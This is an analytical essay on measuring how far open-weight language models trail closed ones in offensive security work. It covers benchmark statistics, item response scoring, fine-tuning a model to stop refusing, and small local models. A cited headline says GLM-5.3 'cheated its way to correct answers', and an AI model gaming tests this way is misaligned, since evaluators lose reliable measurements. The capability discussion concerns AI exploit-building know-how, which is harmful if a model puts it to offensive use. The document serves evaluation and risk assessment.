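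In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much fine-tuning could add to a model's capabilities. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the researchers trained a version that didn't refuse and then trained it further on security tasks. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

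The training set had 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The team kept a set of professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test. Because the agent could browse the web, the team blocked sites with solutions and any page that contained a flag or, in most cases, a challenge's name. They saw no cheating with the browser.

Fine-tuning raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Every version scored below OpenAI's closed model o3. On the simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Supervised training on successful runs and choosing the best of several proposed actions added at most four points. The team estimated that reaching 75% on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each one, which might be practical when searching public code but would be hard to hide on a live system.

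Removing refusals could help little, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up early. The agent didn't try the browser in 74% of runs, and it found something useful with it in only 4%.

OpenAI was judging its own model, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. But the security comparison, which was only with o3, probably favored gpt-oss because the team used the ordinary version of o3. gpt-oss's lower score is therefore more convincing. The study is weaker evidence of an upper limit on what fine-tuning could achieve, because the harness was simple and the training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

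The 2025 study's results are a poor guide to the open-weight models of late 2026, which are much better agents. Every model in the study failed without hints, whereas Kimi K3 has completed a whole simulated network. Z.ai has also reported large gains from further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments, and that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, all the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from fine-tuning.

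This doesn't show that an outside attacker could achieve as much, because Z.ai built the original model and has the data and staff to improve it. Z.ai also reported the CyberGym score itself, on a public benchmark. The score is higher than Claude Fable 5's, but that comparison means little without a count of Fable's refusals. In 2025, o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so OpenAI could use the public version as a fair measure of o3's ability.

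Developers also have to choose which models to compare a new release with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the open-weight model Beam with 12 other open models and rates its effect on cyber offense as limited. Such a comparison measures what one more release would add to the models attackers can already download. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that measure alone, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of ability even if each one added only a little.

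## Estimating how far open-weight models trail closed ones

When evaluators say an open-weight model is four months behind, they usually mean it performs about as well as the best closed model did four months earlier. This delay is called the capability lag. To estimate it from success rates, evaluators have to decide which differences could be due to chance, combine tests of unequal difficulty, and work out when closed models reached the same level.

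### Uncertainty in a success rate

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. The best single estimate of its success rate is therefore 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 44.5%. A model with the lower rate would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a model with the higher rate would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at most once. Ten failures in ten attempts would still be compatible with a success rate as high as 31%.

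In the comparison by UK AISI / CAISI, the strongest closed models completed the network in six and seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in one. If Kimi K3 were equally reliable, a gap at least as large as one against six would occur about 6% of the time, and a gap at least as large as one against seven about 2%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts partial progress. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, and the most capable closed models averaged 28.5.

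More attempts at the same network would narrow these intervals, but they wouldn't show how the models do on other networks. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Reducing the uncertainty about generalized accuracy requires testing the models on new tasks.

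Comparing two models task by task gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them than comparing their average scores. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 138 of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and GLM-5.2 solved 112, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is 4.2 points if we treat the two scores as independent. But tasks that both models solved, or both failed, are no evidence that either is better. Suppose Opus 4.8 alone solved 36 challenges and GLM-5.2 alone solved 10. A paired comparison would then have a standard error of 2.3 points. If the numbers were 70 and 44, it would be 3.7 points. CAISI's report contains only the averages, so readers can't make the paired comparison.

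### The item response model

Average success rates are hard to compare when models have taken different tests. CAISI therefore uses a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The probability that a model solves a task is

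*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. As long as the models' tests overlap enough, they don't all have to attempt every task. For its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI placed 35 models on one scale using 16 benchmarks.

The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are e^(*θ* − *δ*). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI converts abilities to an Elo scale, named after the chess rating system, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds:

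odds ratio = 10^(Elo difference / 400)

GPT-5.5 has an Elo of 1260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. The difference is 460 points, so the odds ratio is 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1. CAISI gives each score a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the ratio is between about 11 and 18. What this means for the chance of success depends on the task:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance under the model |
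|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The published benchmark scores seem to show a much smaller gap. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%, an odds ratio of about 5. On FrontierScience, a set of science problems, they scored 79% and 74%, an odds ratio of 1.3. Averaging over tasks of very different difficulty can make the gap look smaller. If DeepSeek had a 99% chance on half the tasks in a test and a 1% chance on the rest, it would average 50%. A model with 14 times its odds on every task would average only 56%.

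The item response model also makes strong assumptions. It gives each language model a single ability, so it can't represent one that is good at cryptography but poor at attacking websites. It also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, and that a very weak model has almost no chance of guessing the answer. More complex versions relax the last two assumptions, but CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well.

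A single ability may be too simple a measure, because the gap between two models varied by benchmark in CAISI's own earlier data. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 were almost level on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws (66.7% and 65.6%), but GPT-5 led on Cybench by 73.5% to 46.9%. Among open-weight models, Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on CVE-Bench (50.5% to 42.2%) but scored lower on Cybench (40.0% to 49.5%). Cybench has only 40 tasks, so the open-weight reversal could be chance, but GPT-5's 27-point lead is less likely to be.

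The model also assumes that, once ability and difficulty are known, success on one task doesn't affect the chance of success on another. That is doubtful for ExploitBench if each capability flag counts as a separate task, because an agent usually needs the lower flags to earn the higher ones. The model also requires each task's difficulty to stay constant. A task whose solution has entered the training data becomes easier for new models but not for old ones, which can make the new ones look more able than they are.

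### Imputed scores

DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an imputed score. CAISI ran the model on some of the tasks and used the item response model to estimate its score on the whole set. This kind of calculation estimates the model's ability from the tasks it was run on and the difficulty of the remaining tasks from other models' results. It then uses both estimates to calculate the probability that the model would solve each remaining task.

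Imputing results for the missing tasks with an item response model is better than averaging only the completed tasks, which might be easier or harder than the rest. But imputation can't detect a weakness that appears only on the missing tasks, and it can't test the item response model because it assumes that the model is correct. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains in its overall score for DeepSeek, and the imputed result is the only security score the report lists for DeepSeek.

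### From scores to months

One way to estimate the lag is to find the earliest closed model that scored about as well as the open-weight model and compare their release dates. Another is to fit a line to the scores of the best closed models over time and measure how long ago the line passed the open-weight model's score. CAISI's charts include such lines, which it fits to frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards. It counts a model as frontier if its estimated ability was higher than that of any earlier release from the same country.

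The two methods can give different estimates. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. If GPT-5's Elo was also about 800, closed models gained about 58 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, the 28-point margin on DeepSeek's score amounts to half a month. The choice of method could change the estimated lag much more. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 999. An open-weight model with the same score in April would be two months behind if the evaluator matched it to Opus 4.6, but about four and a half months behind if the evaluator used a line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

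Release dates are sometimes unclear as well. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August about two weeks before it planned to publish the weights. A lag measured at release also goes out of date. If no better open-weight model appears, the lag grows by a month every month, even if closed models don't improve.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability, since closed models may be improving faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI estimated the doubling time of the best models' time horizons at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI also found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

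With an 8-month doubling time, a lag of 6–10 months means that closed models can complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models can. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4–7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long, so the gap in task length is no smaller. However, the February figure also covers the whole period since late 2024. If 4.7 months is right for both groups of models, the ratio fell from 2.4–4.4 to 1.8–2.8. It is therefore uncertain whether open-weight models became closer in ability or only in time.

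### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

The two government institutes have published these estimates:

| Open-weight model | Evaluator and test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, 70 narrow security tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
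| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, security | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 70 narrow security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails closed models by eight months, while AISI estimates five. These estimates don't conflict, because CAISI's covers mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning as well as security. For GLM-5.2, CAISI calculated a separate security scale using ExploitBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench. On that scale it estimated a lag of four months, which agrees with AISI's result on narrow tasks.

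AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months for both models, but this range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even at release. DeepSeek's lag behind the closed frontier on that test must therefore be longer than seven months.

On the simulated network The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight than its results on narrow tasks because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, though it found broadly similar results on its other networks.

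Irregular found the same pattern in its private tests. It judged GLM-5.2's technical skill on narrow tasks comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GLM-5.2 solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks, where all three closed models did better. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage but failed to finish the attack. Three sets of tests therefore put GLM-5.2 close to closed models from about four months earlier on short tasks, and the two that include long tasks show it further behind on those.

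### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI didn't convert Kimi K3's results into a lag in months. They estimated the model's overall security ability from ExploitBench alone, so its interval on CAISI's chart is wider than those of other models. Kimi K3 captured 32% of the flags and completed an average of six more steps of The Last Ones than GLM-5.2.

The estimated lag depends on whether one successful run is enough to count as catching up. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was the first model to complete both of AISI's original simulated networks. Kimi K3 came out in July and completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If one success is enough, the lag is about three months, but that result doesn't show that Kimi K3 had matched Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten.

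Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That suggests a lag of about seven months for a first success on this suite, close to AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where agents look for unknown flaws in real systems.

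Irregular thinks the remaining gap has more to do with reliability over long runs than with knowledge of security. GLM-5.2's record supports this, since it matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps. Because errors compound, a difference in reliability per step that looks negligible on single-step tasks can have a large effect on a 32-step network.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 and published its own security results. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* and My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* list these scores:

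| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits for V8) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (tasks completed in six hours) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 score effectively the same on CyberGym, since the 0.7-point difference between them is smaller than the standard error even with 1,507 tasks. GLM-5.3 is still far behind on the two exploit tests, so an evaluator who used only CyberGym would wrongly conclude that there was no lag. Z.ai adjusted the ExploitGym hours for each model's text generation speed.

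Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 is close to CAISI's scores, which makes Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 more believable. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic published its own tests in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) that GLM-5.3 did so in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of at least 2.3, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

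The 410 attempts cover only 41 bugs, and the success rate per attempt is much lower than the share of bugs a model exploits at least once. Anthropic earlier reported that Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 bugs across the original and coached versions of the test combined. The same model can therefore score 14% or 51%, depending on whether the evaluator counts successful attempts or exploited bugs. Comparing Anthropic's 12% for GLM-5.3 with the roughly 20 of 41 bugs that UK AISI / CAISI report for the best closed models would greatly exaggerate the gap.

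Anthropic also tested models on 100 tasks from a private benchmark in which the agent must take control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 and GLM-5.2 on none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos Preview and 0% for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These numbers are too small to rank the models. If GLM-5.3 were no better than GLM-5.2, a split as uneven as 4 to 0 would still occur about 12% of the time.

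Anthropic sells closed models and has argued that powerful open-weight releases are dangerous, so a finding that GLM-5.3 is highly capable supports its position. But CAISI reached a similar conclusion, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for security tasks and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by around four months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3's launch.

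Z.ai's, Anthropic's and probably CAISI's estimates all rely partly on ExploitBench, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Irregular's tests use different tasks and show a clearer gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 and Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12, though the sets of scenarios were not identical. Those closed models are also newer than Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 could match the best closed models of April and still be far behind those of October.

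AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, is a similar case. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved it, but Help Net Security's report lists no open-weight results. Until an open-weight model solves it, nobody can calculate the full lag on that test, only how long it has lasted so far.

### Tests that show a smaller gap

In some tests from late 2026, open-weight models performed nearly as well as closed ones or even better. Vals, an AI evaluation company, built two simulated attacks on company networks. In one, the agent had to break in through a public website. In the other, it had to compromise one company to reach another's network. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved partners, achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%.

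According to the-geek.ru, these are averages over the two tests, which gave very different results. On the harder attack, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek achieved 21 (68%). If both tests counted equally, the OpenAI model scored about 75% on the easier one and DeepSeek about 78%. So the gap was again larger on the longer chain. Vals compared the models at one point in time, which shows a difference in performance but not a lag in months.

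The security company A Security put seven models into its own four-agent system and had them attack web applications it had built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. Each test lab contained 14 flaws, so the gap in one lab is a single flaw. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and included GPT-5.6 Sol. The test left out GPT-6 Astra and all of Anthropic's models, so it can't show that open-weight models have caught up with the best closed ones.

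A Security gave each model the same 100 leads, so the models didn't have to decide where to look. The harness also divided the work among four agents. Both features probably help models that have technical skill but lose track of long tasks. Losing track was GLM-5.2's main weakness in Irregular's tests. For a buyer who plans to use a system like A Security's, this result is more relevant than a lag measured with a simpler harness.

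In a ranking by the consulting firm Booz Allen, Kimi K3 scored 38, GLM-5.2 37 and Claude Opus 4.8 36. But on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 captured 38.1% of the flags and GLM-5.2 21.4%. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 in the ranking, 67 points behind the leader, Mythos, but rivalled Mythos when given an attack harness. If a harness can make that much difference, small gaps in the original ranking are weak evidence of how far apart the models are.

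Token budgets seem to explain less of the disagreement. For its main results on narrow tasks, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. This suggests that the lower limit did not distort the estimates for those two models on those tasks. The 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones could still exaggerate the lag of a model that uses many tokens per step.

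### Public and private tests

The choice between public and private tests can also change the estimate. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's eight-month estimate includes two tests that are not public. V4 Pro scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, where GPT-5.5 scored 79%, and 44% on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro was within five points of GPT-5.5.

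Memorised answers could produce this pattern, but so could a real weakness in abstract reasoning and software work. The gap is also large on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so keeping a benchmark private doesn't fully explain a large gap.

Memory of training data may matter more for newer models. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes to confirm what it had already found. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, but without rates for both open and closed models, we can't tell whether memory makes the gap between them look larger or smaller.

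### Two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI's report of July 8, 2026 gives GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the joint report on Kimi K3, published on July 23, gives GLM-5.2 24%. Neither explains the difference. CAISI can't have copied the 24.4% that Z.ai published at the launch of GLM-5.3, because the joint report came out three weeks before that launch and was last updated two days before it.

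Chance alone may explain the difference. CAISI gives a standard error of 0.9 points for the first score, which matches a calculation based on three runs on each of 41 bugs, with all 1,968 possible flags treated as independent. The standard errors for the other three models in CAISI's table fit the same calculation. Even if the flags are independent, the gap of about 2.6 points between the two scores is only about twice its standard error.

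However, the flags are not independent, because an agent that fails to trigger a bug loses nearly all the higher flags at once. If the 16 flags in a run were always won or lost together, the standard error would be 3.7 points instead of 0.9. The true standard error probably lies between the two, so a second set of runs could easily produce 24%. The harness, the number of runs or the scoring may also have changed.

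The discrepancy affects how much progress Kimi K3 appears to have made. Its lead over GLM-5.2 is 8 points if GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and almost 11 if it scored 21.4%. Both reports should have stated the number of runs, and the second should have noted that its score replaced an earlier one.

### Objections to CAISI's method

The most obvious objection to CAISI's DeepSeek result is that an American agency could have chosen tests on which a Chinese model does badly. CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results, but such a suite can still represent some abilities poorly. The report also includes a chart comparing the benchmarks DeepSeek published with those from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek lags. That chart exaggerates the contrast, though the eight-month estimate uses the full suite.

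CAISI used the same budgets and harness for every model to make the results comparable, so the results don't show how many months longer or shorter the lag would be with a harness tuned to each model. For its GLM-5.2 estimate, CAISI also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the estimate compares the models rather than the public services.

The equal weighting of five domains is also open to question. It is simple, but a security team has little use for a score that is one-fifth mathematics. CAISI's separate security scale for GLM-5.2 is a clear improvement, although it uses only four benchmarks, two of them old. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index to judge how large an advance Mythos Preview was. This reduces the influence of any one test, but most of the fifteen measure how well a model builds exploits, so the index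 has little to do with defensive work.

Outsiders also can't check the fit from CAISI's reports, which give the formula and the average scores but not each model's result on each task. With those results, other researchers could allow for more than one kind of ability, leave out the imputed scores or remove ExploitBench, and see how many months the estimate moved. CAISI could publish the results for its public benchmarks without revealing any private tasks.

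## Comparing small quantized models with large proprietary ones

The open-weight models that come closest to closed ones in security work are far too large for a laptop. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so its weights would fill about 377 GB at 4 bits each. Some people claim that a model about a twentieth of that size, running on a personal computer, is already good enough. A commentary in Lawfare argues that an attacker who relied on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could now automate as much with a locally hosted Qwen 3.6. MindFort's *How Good Is Qwen 3.8 for Cybersecurity*, a vendor's test on web applications, reports that Qwen 3.8 27B tied GPT-5.5, with 45 validated findings each.

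A model that fits on a laptop is usually small and quantized. Comparing it with a closed model therefore changes both size and quantization, and often the prompts, the harness or the budget too. Other tests leave out the large model. TrustedSec's *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, for example, covers only models that run locally.

### Lebovic's ten scenarios

Noah Lebovic, who writes the blog Dual Use, built ten penetration-testing scenarios from unpublished flaws, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. A perfect score means the model found the flaw and exploited it without help. Each model ran once per scenario and received scores at 5 million and 25 million tokens. If a model stopped early, the harness sent a standard message telling it to continue.

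Lebovic (2026) reports in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that GLM 5.1 outscored Claude Opus 4.6. The much smaller Qwen 3.6 35B A3B completed one exploit that both missed. Small Qwen models had improved quickly, since the previous generation couldn't complete the evaluation. The large Qwen 3.5 397B also did badly, despite good scores on public benchmarks.

The benchmark uses unpublished flaws, which no model can have memorised, and requires a working exploit, which is hard to fake. The flaws were first found in work with closed models, so the set leans towards what closed models can find, which makes GLM 5.1's lead more impressive.

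The small model's success is much weaker evidence, because results from a single run per scenario depend heavily on chance. Suppose Qwen had a 20% chance of success on every scenario, and GLM 5.1 and Opus 4.6 each had 60%. Qwen would be the only one to succeed on a given scenario 3.2% of the time (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4), and on at least one of the ten 28% of the time. If all three had a 50% chance on every scenario, the probability of at least one such result would be 74%. The result is therefore unsurprising even if the small model is far weaker. Lebovic writes that it "regularly" outperforms Opus 4.6 in some scenarios, but one run of each can't establish that.

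Some runs also ended before the model had spent its budget, despite the continuation message, so a score at 25 million tokens may come from a run that used far fewer. In other runs, subagents (helper agents that take on part of the work) refused to cooperate, which may have lowered the score.

It is also unclear whether the result applies to a model running on a laptop. Lebovic describes the small Qwen as a model "a quantized version of which can run on a laptop", but the quantized version may not have produced the score. If Lebovic used a hosted copy at 8 or 16 bits, the result shows what the full model can do, and someone would have to repeat the test with a 4-bit copy to support the claim about laptops.

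Lebovic says that the small Qwen is "not a drop-in replacement for Opus". Opus 4.6 was also no longer the best closed model by then. In the same benchmark, Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 both beat GLM 5.1.

### Pooling two models

Four days later, *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) added DeepSeek V4 Pro to the benchmark. The model did worse than GLM 5.1 overall but succeeded in different places. When Lebovic took the better of the two models' results on each scenario, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7.

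Pooling gives the open-weight side two attempts and 50 million tokens per scenario, against 25 million for the other side. Lebovic considers this fair because money limits most real users more than tokens do. A full DeepSeek run cost $3.57 and an Opus 4.7 run cost $129.24, about 36 times as much. These prices must cover all ten scenarios, since 25 million tokens cost only about $21 at AISI's rate for Claude Opus 4.6. The open-weight pair's cost also includes a GLM 5.1 run, for which Lebovic gives no price.

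Part of the gain from pooling two models comes from trying twice. Suppose GLM succeeds 60% of the time on half the scenarios and 10% on the other half, and DeepSeek does the reverse, so each model alone averages 35%. Two GLM runs would solve 84% of the first half and 19% of the second, an average of 51.5%. One run of each model would solve 64% of both halves. Of the 29-point rise from pooling, 16.5 points come from the second attempt and 12.5 from the difference between the models. A second run of GLM 5.1 would have separated the two effects in Lebovic's data.

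An attacker can realistically pool two models' outputs and keep whichever exploit works. Pooling helps less in code review because it also combines the models' false alarms.

The pooled result doesn't support the claim about laptops either. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 need servers. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller model released alongside V4 Pro, didn't complete an exploit in any scenario.

### The dispute over AISLE's tests

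The best-known argument for small models comes from Fort at AISLE. In Fort's first test, all eight models were given an isolated function and spotted the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found, but most of those given the patched version said it was vulnerable too.

A second flaw that Anthropic had showcased, a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, was harder because understanding it requires working out what happens when very large sequence numbers wrap around. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole chain of errors, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust. GPT-OSS-120b has only 5.1 billion active parameters, but it would need about 60 GB of memory at 4 bits, more than most laptops have.

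Some prompts also helped the models with hints, such as a suggestion to consider wraparound, and Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan. The models had no tools, so they could discuss exploitation but not attempt it. When Fort described the main practical obstacle Mythos had faced in building its FreeBSD exploit, no model proposed Mythos's solution, though several suggested untested alternatives.

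Critics objected that this left out the hardest parts of the job, finding the right code and building a working exploit. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the search matters. It ran five models eight times each, first on the whole file and then on the vulnerable function, without AISLE's hints. Given the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two runs, and the other four models never did. Given only the function, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the flaw in every run, and Qwen 3.6 Plus did so in seven. Given the whole OpenBSD file, the models put the right function first in only one of 40 runs.

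Three models identified the nature of the flaw in the FreeBSD function every time and missed only Semgrep's strictest definition of a full answer. Semgrep's conclusion that no model found either flaw without extremely revealing hints is therefore too strong for that function. The results do show that narrowing the search greatly helps both large closed models and cheaper ones, though Semgrep sells code-scanning tools and so has an interest in that conclusion. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used two of the same closed models in a workflow that split the code into chunks, and concluded that public models already had the abilities Anthropic described. Some of the disagreement between Semgrep and Vidoc is therefore about harnesses.

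AISLE responded by building the missing search. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes nano-analyzer, a simple program that sends every file in a codebase through three stages. A model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the code. Fort tested it on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the patch, with three runs on each version.

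| Model | Flaw found in the old version | Patched version cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In Fort's earlier test, GPT-OSS-20B raised a false alarm on the patched function in all three runs. It raised none here, probably because of the review rounds.

Fort then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and the team examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. A maintainer confirmed one new bug, and the team reported a 26-year-old memory error whose severity was still undecided. All the work, including an OpenBSD scan, cost less than $100.

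This answers much of the objection about search. But the kernel scan used GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, so it doesn't show that an open-weight model on a laptop could do the same. Fort doesn't say in the post how many of the hundreds of findings were false, and he reports neither a working exploit nor a rediscovery of the OpenBSD flaw. His later essay, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, adds that AISLE found three more FreeBSD flaws after Anthropic had finished its own scan, which is evidence for AISLE's commercial system as a whole.

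An independent repeat, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, ran nano-analyzer on about 50 files with Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-20b. Neither model reported the known flaw in that scan. When the blogger rescanned the relevant file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs, and gpt-oss-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14. The first scan alone would have suggested that neither model could find the flaw.

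False alarms were the more lasting problem. Gemma's first run reported 30 flaws. Only one was real, and it wasn't the one the blogger was looking for. An extra stage, in which the same model judged whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw, cut the list to five. In a separate check, this stage kept the known flaw in all five attempts.

### Tests of local and compact models

Gemma succeeded in 17 repeats, 12 with a hosted copy and five with a local copy at 4 bits. Comparisons of precision on security tasks are rare, and this one shows no drop in success at 4 bits. But the local copy's true success rate could be as low as 48%, because it made only five attempts, and the task was only to read one file.

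*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) found that quantizing two security-tuned models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, lowered their scores on tests of security knowledge by less than one point at 8 bits and about three to four points at 4 bits.

Long tasks can reveal much larger losses from quantization, especially below 4 bits. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) compares copies of Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that each take an agent about 150 tool calls.

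| Copy | Bits per weight | Tasks solved, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 4.16 | 90% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 63% |
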